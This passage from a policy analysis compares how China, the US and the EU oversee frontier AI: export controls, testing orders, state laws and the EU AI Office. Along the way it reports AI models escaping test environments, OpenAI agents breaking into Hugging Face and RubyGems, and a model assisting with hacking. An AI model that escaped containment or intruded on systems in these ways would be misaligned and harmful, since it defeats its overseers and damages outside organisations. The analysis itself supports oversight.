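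"Clear" is too strong here, because the announcement describes a duty to register and mentions no approval that an exporter could fail to get. Six days would also have been very little time to test two companies' models for dangerous abilities. The registrations show that large developers cooperate with MOFCOM and that the process is quick, but not whether the ministry would ever refuse a release.

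Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since. Earlier revisions also took months. One that MOFCOM proposed in December 2022 took about a year to finish, and another from January 2025 took about six months. The registration duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect, so it could continue well into 2027.

### Whether a trade rule can protect people at home

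Almost every open-weight release is also an export, because people abroad can download the weights as soon as a developer publishes them on an international platform. A trade rule therefore suits these models, and MOFCOM could control their release if it stopped granting automatic licences. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes this view, arguing that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, although it is not doing so.

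The ban on malicious-code technology could be stronger still, because a company cannot get a licence for a prohibited export. Its effect depends largely on whether it would apply to a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware, or only to tools built for that purpose. The broad reading is supported by the reasons MOFCOM gave, which were that the technology could be used to attack critical systems, that it could do harm if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained it, and that AI should stay under human control. But under that reading MOFCOM would have to decide which models were good enough at hacking to fall under the ban, and it has no testers of its own. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer operating guidance.

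Whatever their final wording, the export rules cannot address other dangers. A criminal in China can use a dangerous model that never leaves the country, and a foreign criminal can use it through an API. Loss of control, the danger that Xi emphasised, can also occur without an export. A powerful model might escape from a test environment inside its developer's own laboratory, and no agency would learn of this through the export system.

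The thresholds also measure how advanced a model is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Someone could train a much smaller model specifically for hacking and stay below all three. The ranking is especially ill-suited as a safety test because an older model becomes easier to export once better models push it out of the top ten, even though its capabilities haven't changed. MOFCOM has said it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which is reasonable for a trade ministry because an old technology is no longer worth protecting. An old model also adds little danger once criminals have better ones, but releasing it could still do a lot of harm if the better ones are closed and well guarded.

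Chinese scholars had proposed something closer to a safety rule. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier plan that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and companies would in principle not publish the technology most important to national security. The October draft also has tiers but requires no security assessment for an ordinary open release. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar developers from publishing any weights that others could use to find system vulnerabilities or work out how to make chemical or biological weapons.

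### The releases of 2026

Huang's rule would almost certainly have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. According to Axios, some of the vulnerabilities the company listed alongside the model were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Z.ai chose to release the model in stages, and no agency is known to have required this.

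Private pressure may have contributed to Z.ai's delay. By early July, MOFCOM had called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks also covered unreleased models. Z.ai announced its delay about five weeks after the meetings were reported. It may have been trying to head off a stricter rule, but it also had its own good reason to be careful with a model that could break into so much software.

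Kimi K3 is a clearer test because a foreign government found a problem and China had a chance to respond. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. In August it emerged that K3 had bypassed a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. A joint American and British analysis found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although Chinese models were still well behind the best American ones at such operations.

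No Chinese agency appears to have ordered Moonshot to act on either finding. By August there was little point in ordering it to withdraw the weights, but an agency could still have demanded better safeguards on Moonshot's own online service or a test of its next model before release. Western governments have done much of the public testing of Chinese models. According to Just Security, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on them since January 2025 and found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. In China, the nonprofit Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026), runs a monitoring platform. It reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

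Moonshot did remove cyberattack material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. This shows restraint, since companies like to advertise high scores, but the new model is still far better at hacking than the one that had worried the British and American testers.

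The October draft is very unlikely to have prompted the change, because it came out only a week before the release and developers choose their training data well before that. The British findings or MOFCOM's summer talks with the industry are more plausible influences, though Moonshot is not known to have taken part in those talks.

According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November. The registration duty was in force by then, so Moonshot should have had to register the model first if it is as large as K3. Registration would still have left the company to decide whether to publish.

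### What a single authority would change

China has no general AI law, but scholars have drafted several. Unlike the export catalogue, such a law could make one body responsible for dangerous models wherever companies build or use them.

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), would apply to developing AI as well as offering it to the public, so it could cover a model that a company used only internally. Developers would have to assess the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision. The draft gives the "main oversight department" for AI several powers, such as appointing another operator to take over a computing centre if serious risks arise there.

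The English translation switches between "department" and "departments", and Chinese nouns usually do not show whether they are singular or plural. The difference matters because a single department could order a developer to stop without asking anyone else, whereas a law that gave the work to "departments" might leave authority divided as it is now. The oversight department would also have to direct industry groups to draw up a catalogue of recommended AI models and help the industry get data. It would therefore have the same two jobs as MIIT, promoting AI and regulating it.

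The rival Model Law, from a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was clearer. Its first version, in 2023, proposed a national AI office as the main regulator. Such an office could end disputes over who should act, but it would need testers and would have no other regulator as backup. Neither text has official standing. Cheung and Wang stress that the Model Law is independent research that no part of the government requested. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, so a binding law may still be years away.

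### Why so little is binding

One possible reason is that officials recognised the danger late, which is partly true for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and MOFCOM began closed-door talks with companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The draft followed in October, about six months after Mythos. The CAC took a little over four months after ChatGPT's launch to draft its generative AI rules, so the response to Mythos was not unusually slow.

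The Framework described loss of control in 2024, so late recognition is a poor explanation for the lack of rules on it. Officials may have thought the danger was real but distant. Webster suggests they may instead expect American companies to run into new dangers first, giving China time to block its own releases. That would be a gamble, and it becomes riskier as Chinese models catch up.

A preference for growth and open models has the most evidence. In July, MOFCOM's options included barring public release. By October, the draft offered automatic licences for open-source releases. In between, companies had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft reflected many of the companies' concerns, according to one of the lawyers' accounts in Yuyuan Tantian's post.

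The government had its own reasons to be lenient. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put China's computing power at only 5% of America's. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. Government offices and the armed forces can also run an open model on their own machines without sending secrets to a foreign company.

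The agencies acted despite their divided authority, avoiding the kind of deadlock that Lieberthal and Lampton's contributors described. Two ministries produced a detailed draft within months, after consulting the ministries responsible for the affected industries, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission also took part in the earlier talks.

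Divided authority probably did shape the result, though. Each agency used the tool it already had. MOFCOM wrote a trade rule, MIIT added an ethics review and an industry benchmark, and the CAC's standards committee updated its guidance. None of these tools was made for deciding whether a dangerous model should be released inside China, so nobody clearly has that job. Consulting several economic agencies may also have given companies more chances to get the draft softened. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies bargained away the option of barring releases or the leadership never wanted it.

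If China's leaders wanted binding domestic controls, they could impose some without reorganising the bureaucracy. The CAC already decides which chatbots can be released to the public, and it could refuse any that failed a hacking test. It has not done so, which suggests that priorities matter more here than divided authority. Lawfare predicts that these priorities will change once criminals use Chinese open-weight models for attacks that embarrass the Communist Party.

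Open weights would be harder to control, even if leaders changed their minds. A developer can publish them without running any service that the CAC has to clear, and MOFCOM cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one by reading a registration form. The ministries could make the automatic licence conditional on a test of the model's hacking ability, run by one of MIIT's institutes. MOFCOM would then have to rely on MIIT, which promotes the industry, to tell it when to refuse a licence.

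## Does it matter that expertise and legal power sit apart? The United States

Several American agencies can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, but no federal law requires a developer to let them. The officials who can give a developer orders mostly rely on powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as trade and military purchasing.

### Who can test and who can order

| Body | Ability to test models | Power over a developer |
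|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks | None; relies on voluntary agreements |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Classified tests of hacking ability | Decides which models the June 2026 order covers, but cannot demand access to them |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | None of its own | None; coordinates agencies |
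| Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Classified tests of knowledge about nuclear weapons | None over commercial models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Not a model tester | Require an export licence; penalise exports without one |
| Pentagon | Mainly through the NSA | Cancel contracts; exclude a supplier |
| California and, from 2027, New York | Little of their own | Require safety plans and incident reports; sue |

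CAISI is the main public tester. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The government has since renamed it CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

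CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so expertise and authority can be separate even within a single department.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a new route for testing models before release. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
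2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

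Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. It does not specify what should happen if the government tests a model and finds it too dangerous to release.

The second step avoids the problem of joint consent, because the NSA must consult the others but does not need their agreement. The order's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen would never qualify. The order also does not mention the Energy Department, although the department's nuclear security arm had been testing Anthropic's models in classified settings since 2024.

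Officials seem to have bargained over the text. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also called for consulting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, directly, while the signed version requires consulting it through the Commerce Secretary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports signs of a continuing contest over which agencies lead, and says it could undermine the order. It also cites the White House's decisions to delay the order and soften its language as evidence of technology executives' influence.

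### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final document to invited companies but did not let them copy it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

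Most of what outsiders know about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risks. Companies must keep a model in a secure environment during the review and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

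The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The reason may be partly practical, since the government cannot expect Moonshot or Z.ai to submit a model for American approval. But the exclusion exempts releases that nobody can reverse, and an American company could presumably avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

Some critics object that the order gives one agency too much power. The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch the NSA's errors. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. This is Landau's argument for redundancy, and it seems sound. A second set of testers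 would add some delay but would not need the power to block anything.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. It relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) whether officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers. Goodwill is a much stronger incentive for a company that sells to the government or fears its export controls than for a smaller company that has never seen the document. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that such smaller companies may not volunteer because they know too little about the framework.

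### Contests over CAISI

CAISI's leadership was unstable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead it, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall about four days later. Burns was still going through onboarding at the time, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, so Burns's past work for the company may have counted against the appointment, but this is a guess. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and an acting head took over.

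CAISI also had competition. In early May, while Commerce was announcing its new testing agreements, the National Cyber Director's office was working on a separate plan. That plan would have required the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations until the government had carried out the June order, according to an online tracker entry, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Reports of the instruction prompted Senator Ted Budd to write to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

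The halt was partial and temporary. NIST has since listed assessments of Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but no comparable new assessment of an American one. There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But secrecy also further separates expertise from legal authority. California's attorney general can sue a developer for misleading the public about a risk, but would struggle to prove it if the best evidence were classified.

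### The export-control order on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before sharing its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models with any foreign national, anywhere in the world, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Lutnick signed the "is informed" letter imposing the requirement. Such letters let the export-control bureau bind a named company immediately, without first writing a general rule.

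The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It nevertheless switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. It probably did so because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

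The legal basis was weak in places. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that one of the provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other main provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and looks like a better fit. According to the essay, Anthropic might also have qualified for an exception for widely disseminated software. A developer of open-weight models would probably have an even stronger claim to that exception, so this power may be weakest over open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

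Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. Anthropic complied immediately, so the letter took effect without a judge considering any of these points. The suspension was temporary, and by December Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

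The case shows that one official can stop a leading American model almost overnight, without other agencies' agreement or an AI law. It is much harder to tell from the case whether the decision was right, because the NSA's benchmark was not due until August and the government had no agreed threshold for comparison. The remedy also fit the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one. In a statement quoted by EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

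Whether the agencies were working at cross purposes depends on how one reads the timing. Trump's order left existing legal powers intact, so Commerce did not contradict it in law. A cynic might say the two complemented each other, because the letter showed other developers what could happen to a company that lost the government's goodwill. But *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo that same month urged national security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies. Any company considering volunteering a model for testing would have noticed the difference in tone.

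### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had begun earlier, over the company's restrictions on its models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut the company off, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

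On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon based the designation on two procurement laws, which Congress wrote mainly to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether the designation was lawful.

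There is better evidence here of agencies pursuing conflicting aims. Press reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The officials who understood the model best apparently wanted it, while the Pentagon officials with the power to exclude suppliers were calling Anthropic a risk.

The dispute also supports the worry that power over developers can be used arbitrarily. The Pentagon punished a company for being stricter than its customer wanted, not for breaking a safety rule. The courts gave the company some protection, which a Chinese company would be unlikely to get.

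### California, New York and the attempts to override them

In the United States, only states have laws written specifically for advanced AI developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

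Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer by attracting bad publicity and exposing internal documents.

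The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this. An official pursuing such a complaint would have to judge a technical dispute without a testing institute to consult. The law requires developers to keep their own promises, so it is also hard to violate if those promises are vague.

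New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could become a second source of expertise if New York pays for technical staff.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden either statute. But a California official considering the first case under SB 53 now has to consider that the Justice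 Department may fight it, as well as the developer.

This division of authority is unusual because the federal government is trying to remove the states' power without replacing it. If the task force succeeded before Congress passed a federal law, it would leave a gap in regulation.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on a stronger, unreleased model. The attack took place between 9 and 13 July, after the agents had been loose on the internet for more than four days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

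Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged about a week later that its agents were responsible, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been notified.

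The FBI was therefore the first federal authority known to be involved. It can obtain evidence through warrants and subpoenas, and the June order had directed prosecutors to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI. But the main hacking statute generally applies only if someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to prove if the company did not know about it. Criminal investigators also cannot order a developer to improve how it contains its models.

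Other authorities could do less:

- CAISI could offer advice. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had been sketching how the government might respond to AI incidents two months earlier, and the centre later published recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation.
- CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to OpenAI.
- The NSA's voluntary framework did not yet exist. It might not have helped much, because officials later encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and one of these agents ran on a model still inside the company.
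- New York's law was not yet in force.

California was the most likely to have a binding claim on OpenAI, but SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, though a lawyer might argue that the agents' behaviour qualified as a reportable incident.

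According to the same article, Congress had passed no law that defined an AI incident, assigned responsibility for investigating one or set a time limit for the investigation. The final framework that officials showed to companies in early August, three weeks after the intrusion, contained no process for reporting incidents publicly.

A reporting rule would also have had limits. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI reportedly did not discover this one by itself. To prevent the intrusion, a rule would have had to require secure containment and monitoring during the model's development and let inspectors check compliance.

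### Division or the lack of a federal rule

To compare the two explanations, suppose the government had merged CAISI, the NSA's AI testers and the Energy Department's experts into a single office before July, but given it no new legal powers. The office would have had a broader view of the dangers and fewer quarrels over who published what. It still could not have required OpenAI to contain its agents or report their escape.

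If Congress had left the agencies as they were but required developers to secure their internal models, let CAISI inspect them, and report any escape to CISA, OpenAI would have had enforceable duties, even if officials had argued over the findings. The lack of a binding federal rule therefore explains more of the weak response to the Hugging Face incident than the division of authority among agencies does.

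A rough calculation shows when this would be true more generally. Suppose developers voluntarily submit 60% of dangerous models, testers recognise 80% of those, and developers heed 70% of the warnings. The framework then stops

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

of dangerous releases. Perfect tests would raise this to 0.42. A rule that made submission and compliance universal would raise it to 0.80. But if testers recognised only 20% of dangerous models, the rule would stop just 20%, and better tests would be worth more. The government's hacking tests may already be good enough for a binding rule to be the better investment. Tests for a model that hides its abilities or escapes its developer's control are less mature.

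A binding rule also seems possible when authority is divided. In October 2023, when authority over AI was as scattered as it is now, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The requirement ended because President Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. This fits the view that political leaders matter most, although Congress could have protected the requirement by putting it into law.

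Divided authority did more damage in other areas. CAISI repeatedly changed leaders and stopped publishing, which made the government's expertise less useful to anyone without a security clearance. The order also focused on hacking and left biological and nuclear dangers to other arrangements. These problems would continue under a badly designed statute.

A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, wants that work in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Openness would help states and courts check the agency's decisions. But much of the government's knowledge about AI hacking will remain at the NSA, so a civilian regulator would also need a legal right to see the NSA's results and staff with security clearances.

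## Does a central enforcer do better? The European Union and Britain

The European Union offers the closest test of giving one body power over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. No national regulator shares that power. Britain's arrangement is almost the opposite. It has a well-funded testing institute that cannot give orders, and several regulators with legal power over how companies use AI.

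### What the AI Office can do alone

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must address risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike China's capability controls, these are binding and do not depend on an export.

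The AI Office can escalate in four steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can commission independent evaluators and give them access to source code.
3. It requires the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It fines the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

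The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public.

The member states cannot veto these steps, but the AI Office is not an independent regulator. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, whose political leaders also want European companies to adopt AI quickly. The Commission therefore has to both regulate AI and promote it, as China's industry ministry does. European companies have less to lose from enforcement, though, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

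### How the Digital Omnibus moved the line

A model is different from the products that companies build with it. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, but a bank might build a customer service chatbot on the same ones. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a product if the same company had developed the model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, made that authority exclusive and widened it:

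| What the AI Act regulates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Other companies' systems | National authorities |
| Systems used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

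The exceptions are mainly for sectors that already have a specialised supervisor (adopted text, Council of the EU, 2026). The AI Office now oversees ChatGPT and the Grok chatbot on X, while a national authority still oversees the bank's chatbot.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger tools for these systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and seal rooms. Under *Article 75c*, a company that ignores certain orders can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the developer with €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. But the right of entry applies only to premises inside the EU, and the Act's chapter on models includes no such right. An inspector could search OpenAI's Dublin office for records about ChatGPT, but could not enter the San Francisco laboratory where the company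 trains its next model.

A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the Act can only ask the AI Office to look into it. This prevents 27 regulators from giving a company conflicting orders, but it removes the backup that defenders of overlapping authority value. If the AI Office misses or ignores a breach, no other body can enforce the Act.

The member states made it easier to ignore a suspected breach. An early compromise text would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a violation, but a second text only allowed it to, Agence Europe reports. The final Article 75a also uses "may". Discretion is sensible for a small office that cannot pursue every suspicion, but it also lets the Commission's political leaders avoid an awkward case. The AI Office has a duty to act only once it has established a breach.

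Some of the procedure is unfinished. In October the Commission published draft rules on companies' access to the evidence against them and the time limit for fining them. The limit would be five years, and each of six investigative steps would restart it, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), which suggests that the Commission expects some cases to be slow.

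### The first four months

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Commission was recruiting more staff that summer. The Omnibus calls for "adequate" staff and money but sets no figure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Office has roughly one evaluator for each of these companies. Providers of the riskiest models got extra questions. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative before August, but he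 concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it now expects providers to have their paperwork ready.

These requests came before any formal investigation. On 11 September, however, a spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

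OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, but the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings, ordered a change to a model or fined anyone.

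The AI Office may already have a breach to punish. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The reporting duty already applied, but the AI Office could not yet fine companies for ignoring it. The episode suggests that a duty without a penalty is easy to neglect, but it offers little evidence about the new powers.

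The member states have been slower than the AI Office. Each had to notify the Commission of a single contact point for enforcement by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some of the other 19 may have chosen their authorities without notifying the Commission. Even so, if national authorities had been responsible for general-purpose models, they would have been very unlikely to question more than 30 developers within three weeks of gaining the power.

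### Models that are still in testing

The most serious legal question for the AI Office is whether the Act covers the incidents that most concern the Office. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption places escapes during testing outside the Office's authority. The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

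Each side has a reasonable case. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market, so applying it to an unreleased model raises complex questions. But a duty to prevent loss of control would be much less useful if it began only at release. The exemption would also be hard to apply to one of the two agents that broke into Hugging Face if that agent's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

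California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem because it explicitly covers internal use. The European law has far larger fines, but its scope is less certain.

The AI Office also has to know whether a developer's answers are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including figures on computing power and test results. Requests for information aren't enough for this, so the AI Office would have to evaluate some models. It has not announced that it has done so under its new powers.

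### Data protection and the lead authority

The EU has a longer record with a different form of centralisation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, cross-border cases are led by the data protection authority in the country where the company has its main European base. For Meta, Google, TikTok and many others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The other national authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute.

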